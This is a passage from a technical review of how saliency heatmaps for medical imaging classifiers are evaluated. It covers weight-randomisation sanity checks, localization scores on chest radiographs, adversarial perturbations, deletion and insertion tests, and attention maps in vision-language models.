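Grad-CAM also did better than the built-in map on some of the B-cos networks. On the RSNA data, with ResNet-50 and the frequency filter, its overlap was 22.9%, compared with 9.6% for the built-in map, although only the built-in map adds up to the score.

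## Tests that change the model or its prediction and watch the map

Heatmaps are hard to check directly because nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary diagnostic classifier looks like. It is easier to change the model or its prediction and see how the map responds. A map that explains a classifier should change when the classifier loses what it learned in training. One might also expect it to change when a small alteration to the scan reverses the prediction. If a developer retrains the same network and the new version works equally well, a radiologist would hope to see similar maps. These tests don't require an expert to mark the disease.

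### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a classifier or training data. Some of the heatmaps looked very similar to the edge detector's output. An object's outline often looks like a reasonable explanation, so a viewer can't tell by eye whether a map depends on the classifier.

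Their first test destroys the classifier in stages:

1. Compute a heatmap from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a variant, the researchers scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if a method's maps stayed the same when diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, the maps could not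 have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The researchers used everyday photographs and small pictures of digits and clothing. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When the comparison took account of the signs of the values, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When it ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero whatever the weights, so the background stays blank. Here is an example with four pixels from a picture of a white digit on black:

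| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient, trained | Map, trained | Average gradient, scrambled | Map, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.6 | −0.54 |
| Digit | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

In the scrambled network's map, both of the digit's values have the opposite sign, but software that displays only their magnitude would show the digit in both maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

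The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the similarity measure. On the photographs, the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the original and scrambled maps was about as high for Grad-CAM as for the two methods that failed.

### What a pass or a fail means

A method can fail the weight test because of the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a digit contains nothing else, so an untrained network responds to the digit, as a trained network should. The maps from the two networks can therefore be similar even when the heatmap method works properly.

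Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers test it on. To remove the confounding, they average the difference between the trained and the random network's maps over several tasks t that could have produced the same picture x:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

S is the heatmap, M_t the network trained on task t, and M′ the random network. A method fails only if this average is close to zero.

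They then designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one responds to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and for the last two tasks both it and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object.

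This is consistent with the proof that maps of this kind barely depend on the class. A network trained to ignore baboons may stop responding to them in its early layers. Guided backpropagation can show that change but may still give nearly the same map for every class the network recognises. The new tasks test whether a map depends on training. A radiologist who asks about pneumothorax and then about edema also needs the map to depend on the class.

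Passing the weight test shows only that the map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM maps turned upside down would also pass, because they would change just as much as the originals when the weights were scrambled, yet they would mark the wrong places. Random speckle generated from the weights would do better than any real method, since no two maps would be alike. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. It can still rule out a method for a particular task if the network clearly relies on different parts of the image before and after training but the map stays the same.

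### Eight methods on chest radiographs

The objection about single objects applies less to chest radiographs, which contain ribs, a heart, a diaphragm and often tubes and wires. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on two collections of chest radiographs. One collection had 10,675 images with outlines of any pneumothorax, and the other had 14,863 with boxes around any pneumonia. The researchers trained two convolutional networks, Inception V3 and DenseNet-121, to classify each disease as present or absent. Their respective AUROCs on the test images were 0.889 and 0.909 for pneumothorax, and 0.936 and 0.927 for pneumonia.

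The eight methods were the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, Smooth Integrated Gradients and XRAI. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the scan, and Smooth Integrated Gradients does the same with Integrated Gradients maps. XRAI divides the scan into small regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients values.

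Arun and colleagues found that no method they tested met all four of their criteria: the maps should locate the disease, change when the network's weights are scrambled, and stay similar both when the same network is retrained and when a different network does the same task.

To measure localization, they treated each pixel's value on the map as a prediction of whether the pixel lies inside the expert's outline. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that is highlighted. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the fraction of the image inside the outline.

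The maps were compared with two alternatives. The first was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient. The second was the output of a network trained to mark the disease itself (a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia).

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
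| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method to beat the average outline. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did about as well as the average, so a radiologist would have learned about as much about the location from knowing where a pneumothorax usually appears. The other four methods did significantly worse.

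The researchers also calculated the pixel-level AUROC for each method. It is a less demanding measure here because correctly leaving large areas of the image blank raises the score.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.624 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.669 | 0.787 |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients | 0.640 | 0.608 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
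| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.687 | 0.763 |
| Average outline | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.874 | 0.947 |

Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for anyone who wants to locate a disease. Such a network needs training images with outlines or boxes, which take much more work than yes-or-no labels, and it doesn't show what the classifier used. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may have used chest tubes outside the outlines, so low localization scores don't necessarily mean the heatmaps are unfaithful.

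Comparing trained and random networks gives better evidence about the maps themselves. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and Smooth Integrated Gradients located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained, even though the trained network recognised pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.936.

### A pass mark that varies with the method

For the weight test, Arun and colleagues scrambled the weights of Inception V3 from the output down, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. For each method, they limited how similar the new map could be to the old one, using the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if scrambling all the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient would.

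| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after scrambling | Limit | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM after scrambling | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | fail | 0.173 | 0.200 | pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | fail | 0.253 | 0.315 | pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | fail | 0.230 | 0.212 | fail |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | fail | 0.324 | 0.600 | pass |
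| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | pass | 0.369 | 0.542 | pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | fail | 0.723 | 0.646 | fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | pass | 0.234 | 0.299 | pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | pass | 0.494 | 0.564 | pass |

These results differ from those of Adebayo and colleagues, who found that the input gradient passed and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Several pneumothorax results are too close to the limit to mean much. Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, while the input gradient failed by 0.011, and the standard deviations were between 0.046 and 0.106. Guided backpropagation also stayed above its limit until the very last layer was random.

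The limit is easier to meet for methods whose maps look much the same for every patient. On the pneumonia data, Integrated Gradients failed with an SSIM of 0.230, while Guided Grad-CAM passed with 0.494. Scrambling changed the Integrated Gradients maps more, but those maps also differed more between patients, so their limit was stricter.

XRAI was the best at locating disease, so someone who chose a heatmap method by localization score alone would have picked it. But it clearly failed the weight test on both collections, and only one other method failed on both. XRAI probably locates disease well partly because it divides the scan into regions, which gives its maps plausible boundaries whatever the network has learned.

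### Training the network again

Training starts from partly random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Arun and colleagues trained Inception V3 twice for each disease. The second versions had AUROCs of 0.907 for pneumothorax and 0.940 for pneumonia, close to those of the first. They then measured the SSIM between the two versions' maps of the same radiograph, and between the maps of Inception V3 and DenseNet-121.

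| Comparison | Pneumothorax: best heatmap | Worst heatmap | Pneumonia: best heatmap | Worst heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained twice | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.836 (XRAI) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
| Different designs | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.169 (input gradient) | 0.754 (XRAI) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |

The outputs of two separately trained U-Nets had an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax, and those of two RetinaNets had 0.802 on pneumonia. The U-Net figure is probably high partly because a pneumothorax covers little of the image, so both outputs are mostly blank. The researchers also set a minimum of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. On pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM reached it when the same design was trained twice, and no method reached it between models of different designs. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI reached it in both comparisons, while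 guided backpropagation reached it only when the same design was trained twice.

A low score may mean that the heatmap method is unstable or that the two networks learned different rules. If one network relies on the chest drain and the other on the edge of the collapsed lung, they could have the same AUROC, and faithful maps should then disagree. Arun and colleagues accept that two models need not have the same explanation, though they consider some agreement desirable. Covering the drain and rerunning both networks would help determine whether the low score comes from an unstable method or from different rules.

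High agreement between maps is also ambiguous, because it can come from the scan rather than from what the networks learned. On pneumothorax, a trained network's maps were more similar to those from its scrambled version, which could no longer diagnose the condition, than to those from a second trained network. For XRAI, the SSIM was 0.814 with the scrambled version and 0.643 with the second trained network. The gap was wider for SmoothGrad, with SSIMs of 0.565 and 0.176 respectively.

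Retraining can also change how well a map appears to locate disease. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* compares five training runs on CheXpert, a Stanford chest radiograph dataset, that differed only in their random starting weights. The overlap between the maps' peak regions and the experts' outlines varied substantially between runs. Accuracy varied too, so the networks were not fully equivalent. Still, many studies report a localization score from a single trained network, and that score may partly reflect chance.

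### Changing the scan by an invisible amount

The weight test compares a working classifier with a deliberately damaged one, which radiologists will never use. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) changed the scan instead of the classifier. They trained ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 to detect five findings on CheXpert radiographs and tested seven heatmap methods on 202 images.

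In the first experiment, an optimisation program searched for tiny changes to the pixels that reversed the prediction while keeping the heatmap the same. In one example, the probability of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, although the radiograph looked identical and the highlighted regions were similar. In the second experiment, the program kept the prediction the same and pushed the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner. The results for DenseNet-121, averaged over the five findings, were:

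| Method | Prediction reversed: AUROC (originally 0.88) | SSIM with original map | Prediction kept: SSIM with original map | SSIM with target square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × image | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
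| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.04 means patients with the finding almost always scored lower than patients without it. In the second experiment, the AUROC stayed at 0.88 for every method. Grad-CAM heatmaps were the hardest to shift towards the square, perhaps because their coarse grid limits detailed changes. ResNet-152 gave similar results.

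Zhang and colleagues summarise each experiment with a prediction-saliency correlation, which measures whether larger changes in the prediction go with larger changes in the map. It runs from −1 to 1, and they regard values above 0.5 as high. The values ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 in the first experiment and from 0.01 to 0.13 in the second. They were low partly because the program had searched for images on which the prediction and the map did not change together. In the second experiment, the predictions also hardly changed, so the map changes had little to correlate with. The values don't describe how the maps behave on ordinary scans.

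A map can also stay the same when the score changes without being wrong. In the earlier example of a classifier that weights every pixel by +0.01 or −0.01, an invisible 1% change to each pixel lowered the score by 5 points. The input gradient consists of the weights, so it is the same before and after the change and describes the classifier exactly both times. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a mid-grey pixel a value of 0.005 or −0.005, and the change shifts each value by 0.0001. These shifts add up to the full 5 points, as completeness requires, but each is 2% of the pixel's value, which is too small to see in a heatmap.

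The second experiment is harder to excuse if you want to know what the classifier generally relies on. The gradient can change a lot while the output barely changes. If the output is x + 0.001 × sin(1000x), the gradient is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.00314, even though the output rises by only 0.00314. Both gradients are correct for their exact inputs. But a radiologist who sees a red patch assumes it would still be there if the noise in the scan were slightly different, and the gradient does not guarantee that.

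Zhang and colleagues also trained two doctors on 150 labelled pairs of radiographs and asked them to pick out the altered image in each of 270 pairs. A thoracic radiologist with 15 years of experience identified 121, and a doctor with two years of postdoctoral experience identified 63. The researchers suggest that experience helps, but guessing would have produced about 135 correct answers. The radiologist's score is close to that. The other doctor's score is so far below it that this doctor may have noticed a difference in many pairs and mistaken the original for the altered image, unless the doctors could leave pairs unanswered.

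The program that altered the images needs access to a classifier's weights, which companies usually keep secret. To test whether a commercial product was also vulnerable, the researchers altered radiographs using three classifiers of their own and ran them through a vendor's research prototype. The prototype's average AUROC over four findings fell by 8.6%, much less than for the classifiers whose weights they knew. But its heatmaps barely changed, with an SSIM above 0.88 between those for the original and altered images.

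## Tests that remove the highlighted regions

Researchers can also test a heatmap by removing the regions it marks and running the classifier again. If the classifier relies on those regions, its output should fall. The occlusion method makes heatmaps this way, but researchers can use removal to check a map from any method. They have to fill the removed region with something, and their choice can decide the result.

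### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two tests that many later studies use. The deletion test removes pixels in order from the highest value on the map to the lowest and records the class probability after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed or restored, and it lies between 0 and 1. With a faithful map, the probability should fall early in the deletion test, giving a low score, and rise early in the insertion test, giving a high score.

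Take again the classifier that gets 4 points of its pneumothorax score from a chest drain and 1 from the upper lung. The radiograph scores 2.31, and an image with neither scores −2.69. Divide the radiograph into five equal areas: the drain, the upper lung, the heart, the shoulder and the abdomen. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B starts with the upper lung, continues with the heart, shoulder and abdomen, and puts the drain last. The probabilities of pneumothorax are:

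| Share removed or restored | Deletion: map A | Deletion: map B | Insertion: map A | Insertion: map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 20% | 0.156 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.156 |
| 40% | 0.064 | 0.788 | 0.910 | 0.156 |
| 60% | 0.064 | 0.788 | 0.910 | 0.156 |
| 80% | 0.064 | 0.788 | 0.910 | 0.156 |
| 100% | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Area under the curve | 0.167 | 0.728 | 0.801 | 0.222 |

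The area is the step of 0.2 times the sum of the four middle values and the average of the first and last. For deletion with map A, this is 0.2 × (0.156 + 0.064 + 0.064 + 0.064 + 0.487) = 0.167. Map A does better on both tests because it ranks the drain first. A radiologist would probably prefer map B, which ranks the collapsed lung first.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps strongly influence both scores. For this reason, some studies stop early or report the early steps separately. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions tests that use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so scores often can't be compared across studies. A score also means little without the score of a random order on the same classifier. In *Look at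 the Variance!*, a random order beat occlusion maps in three of four insertion comparisons on 2,000 photographs.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score better on the deletion test, while spread-out maps score better on the insertion test, where they restore more of the secondary evidence. The paper presents deletion as the better test because the first images it produces are close to the original scan, whereas insertion starts from a black image that doesn't resemble a scan.

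### When the replacement itself lowers the output

A radiograph with black squares is unlike anything the classifier saw during training. The classifier's output may fall because the evidence is gone, or because it responds unpredictably to the squares. A replacement can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if an oval piece of a photograph is restored onto a plain background, a classifier may take it for a balloon. They therefore start their insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. In their deletion test, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

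To see how much damage this can do, suppose that every blackened area in the example lowers the score by a further 3 points, whatever it contained:

| Order of removal | Deletion score without the extra drop | Deletion score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.167 | 0.093 |
| Map B | 0.728 | 0.124 |
| Map A in reverse | 0.801 | 0.163 |

Map B now scores nearly as well as map A, although it still ranks the most important area last. The third row shows how to detect this problem by first removing the areas a map ranks lowest. If the map is faithful, the output should stay high for a long time. If both orders of removal lower the output almost equally fast, the replacement is probably the cause. This reversed deletion passes through the same images as the insertion test, in the opposite order, when both use the same replacement.

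### Retraining, interpolation and masked tokens

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new classifier on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A large drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information the new classifier could not get from the remaining ones. The black areas alone no longer explain the drop, since the new classifier was trained on images that contain them.

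However, ROAR tests a newly trained classifier rather than the original. Suppose the original relies entirely on the chest drain, and a faithful map marks it. If the drains are removed from the scans, a new classifier could learn to use the edge of the collapsed lung and reach the same accuracy, so the faithful map would get a poor score. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels hold information about the disease that the rest of the scan lacks, which depends on the patients' scans at least as much as on the model.

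Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. In their example, the classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removal leaves a hole on the same side, and the new classifier can get the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives the map a bad score.

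They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the shape of the removed area and x′ the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy a new classifier can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the removed region. The third is the information that shape would add to the altered image. If the removed pixels all have a distinctive colour, the altered image already shows the shape, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

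Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With ROAD, the rankings of heatmap methods agreed much better whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Retraining the classifier also changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues skip it, which saves up to 99% of the computation. However, a small interpolated area may still carry some of the evidence, as Petsiuk and colleagues saw with blurring.

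A program can remove a patch without filling it with a colour by blocking attention to the patch's token in every layer, so that the patch contributes nothing to the calculation. This works only in transformers, and a network trained only on complete scans may still respond oddly to an incomplete one.

### Seven methods and four replacements on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the test results depend on what replaces the removed patches. They split 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast, by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier uses one transformer to process each slice of the scan and a second to combine the slices. They tested seven heatmap methods, removed patches in steps of 5%, and averaged the areas under the confidence curves over the three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant).

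The "black" and "white" replacements were values of −10 and 10 on a scale where the test scans' own values all lie in between. The third replacement was the darkest value in the scan, and the fourth was token masking. The deletion scores for a random order and four of the methods were:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
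| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored only slightly better than a random removal order (0.347 against 0.355), and the confidence intervals overlapped. With token masking, the gap was much larger (0.336 against 0.512). Almost all of the increase came from the random order's score, so a study that reported only the heatmap methods' scores would have missed it.

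The test probably went wrong because a few black patches anywhere in the scan made the classifier's output almost independent of the scan. If the output did not depend on the scan at all, the probabilities of the three classes would still add up to 1 and average 0.333, which is close to the random score of 0.355.

The researchers conclude that fixed replacement values make the methods look similar to random masking, and recommend token masking. Their results support a milder conclusion, that a replacement value may work reasonably well if it lies within the range of real scans. Replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan separated Grad-CAM from random masking by 0.153, nearly as much as the 0.176 with token masking.

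Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the two best methods with every replacement, but the differences between them are too small to rank one above the other. They were also the best two on the insertion test with token masking, scoring 0.637 and 0.621 against 0.505 for random. The order of the weaker methods is less certain. HiResCAM and Grad-SAM were about equal on deletion, but HiResCAM was clearly ahead on insertion (0.583 against 0.525). For GMAR with token masking, the paper gives a deletion score of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

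When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lost much of their advantage over random. GMAR and HiResCAM hardly changed, and Grad-SAM improved slightly, from 0.412 to 0.403 (lower is better). Plain attention maps, which contain no class information, scored 0.407 for the last layer and 0.413 for rollout. They were about as good as the averaged maps and no worse than three of the five class-specific methods.

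Much of the advantage of the two best methods therefore seems to come from being given the class to explain, and less from how they combine gradients and attention. This is partly what one would want from a class-specific map, since the test tracks the probability of a single class. However, the averaged versions remove more than the choice of class. They also use absolute gradients, which remove the distinction between evidence for and against a class, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

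The ranking may differ for a better classifier, since this one was right on only 57% of the test scans. The study is also limited to one task, one network design and 116 test scans.

### Rankings that change with the network and the scan

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, had compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on four transformers. They used 520 microscope images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images, and conclude that Grad-CAM did better on every network. Their own tables contradict this:

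| Data and test | ViT: Grad-CAM, Rollout | DeiT: Grad-CAM, Rollout | DINO: Grad-CAM, Rollout | Swin: Grad-CAM, Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, deletion | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.27, 0.36 | 0.82, 0.60 |
| Blood cells, insertion | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, deletion | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.51, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, insertion | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.67, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.62 | 0.69, 0.50 |

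Grad-CAM won ten of the sixteen comparisons, lost five and tied one. It won all of them on DeiT and DINO, but lost every deletion test on ViT and Swin. Barekatain and Glocker call DINO the easiest network to explain because its Grad-CAM maps had the best scores. But some networks lose confidence faster than others whichever patches are removed, and on blood cells DINO also had the lowest deletion score with Rollout. Testing each network with patches removed in random order would have shown how much of DINO's lead came from the maps.

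*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, in a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR) compared far more combinations. It tested 11 heatmap methods on a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures to captions. The images were everyday photographs from ImageNet and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised images. The study ranked the methods on six measures, including deletion and insertion, and averaged the ranks.

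SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but 11th on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP. Rankings also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank (1 is best) of 2.67 on photographs and 7.78 on CT images. Kowsar and colleagues advise testing a method on the network and kind of scan in question before choosing it.

That advice seems sound, but the paper's detailed rank-based recommendations should be treated with caution. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists identical values for two of the six measures, although their definitions differ, so the average effectively counts one result twice. On many medical datasets, both measures are also 0.500 for almost every method. For Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on photographs, the supplement gives an average rank of 4.50 instead of 2.67.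 On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 put nearly all images in one class. On breast ultrasound, the input gradient had a deletion score of 0.915 and an insertion score of 0.855, which means the classifier stayed confident as the supposedly important pixels were removed.

The individual scores are more informative than the average ranks. With ResNet-50 on photographs, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Grad-CAM marks large connected areas, and restoring them quickly makes an object recognisable. Deleting the pixels marked by a speckled map changes the picture all over, which may confuse the classifier even if none of those pixels mattered much. Akter and colleagues' brain-tumour classifiers also ranked in a different order from one faithfulness test to the next.

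*On the evaluation of deep learning interpretability methods for medical images* (Lamprou et al., 2024) checked such tests on networks for which HiResCAM is exact and Grad-CAM is not, so a useful test should score HiResCAM higher. A deletion test, which replaced regions with random noise and averaged the fall in the output, did so for seven of eight networks. Another measure, HAAS, rated almost all the maps as inaccurate, including the exact ones, so it did not help distinguish exact maps from inexact ones.

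By contrast, HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on the breast MRI classifier. The two results are compatible because the proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover the transformer.

### Models that answer questions about radiographs

A vision-language model takes an image and a question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and writes an answer. Developers often display its attention to the image as a heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared this attention with the effect of covering parts of the radiograph. They tested three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, along with the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL and the radiology model LLaVA-RAD.

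For MedGemma, they divided each radiograph into 256 patches, covered one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the attention to each patch. It was −0.098 for the original MedGemma, −0.050 and −0.168 for two fine-tuned versions, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, which they tested on a coarser grid. In these models, patches that got more attention tended to matter slightly less. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so there was hardly any effect to compare with the attention.

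These correlations are small. Even at −0.168, the two rankings share less than 3% of their variation. The confidence intervals exclude zero because the researchers tested hundreds of images. When they ignored the direction of the effects, the correlations for MedGemma's attention were between −0.20 and −0.26. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR, they were slightly positive (0.05 to 0.06). The results are good evidence that attention poorly predicts the effect of covering a patch, but weak evidence that it systematically highlights the wrong places.

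Covering single patches may also miss much of what the models use. An enlarged heart spans many patches, and hiding one of them changes little. For CheXagent, another radiology model, the researchers covered the whole box a radiologist had drawn and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a clearly larger effect on VinDr-CXR (a difference of 0.568), but not a detectably larger one on PadChest (0.038, with an interval that includes zero). Using blur instead of grey on VinDr-CXR gave a difference of 0.692, so the grey colour did not cause the larger effect there.

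As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary chest-radiograph classifiers. These maps matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, which shows that the localization checks can detect a map related to the disease. They do not report the patch-covering correlation for these classifiers, so the value a good map would reach is unknown. On the insertion test, one classifier's maps scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. They count this 0.024 difference as a real effect but describe the vision-language models' differences, which were no larger, as uniformly small.

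Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, replaced grey patches with realistic edits. They started from yes-or-no questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes, and kept a question only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when RadEdit, an image editor for radiographs, removed the finding from the box.
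3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit altered the rest of the image.

This left 3,940 cases across six models, for which the box probably contains what the model used. The selection is severe. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the questions passed. The researchers then measured the overlap between the boxes and the areas that 11 existing methods marked. They also tested their own method, MedFocus, which blacks out anatomical regions such as the heart or the left lung, alone and in some combinations, and selects the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the original answer. Some of the overlaps, in percent, for models that answered directly were:

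| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention marked nearly the whole image, so its marked areas contained practically 100% of the boxes, and no other existing method scored higher on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. Part of the problem was the cut-off for turning maps into boxes. Tuning it raised the average overlap of Integrated Gradients from 13.2% to 26.4%, still well below the 37.9% of MedFocus.

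MedFocus has an advantage on ImaGenome because its list of anatomical regions comes from that collection. On VinDr-CXR it was only about one point ahead of occlusion. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the black boxes in MedFocus with RadEdit, the average overlap fell to 32.3%. Overlap measures agreement with the experts' boxes, so this drop doesn't show that black is a more faithful replacement. Better evidence for their method is that blacking out the selected region lowered the probability of the answer far more than blacking out another area of the same size.

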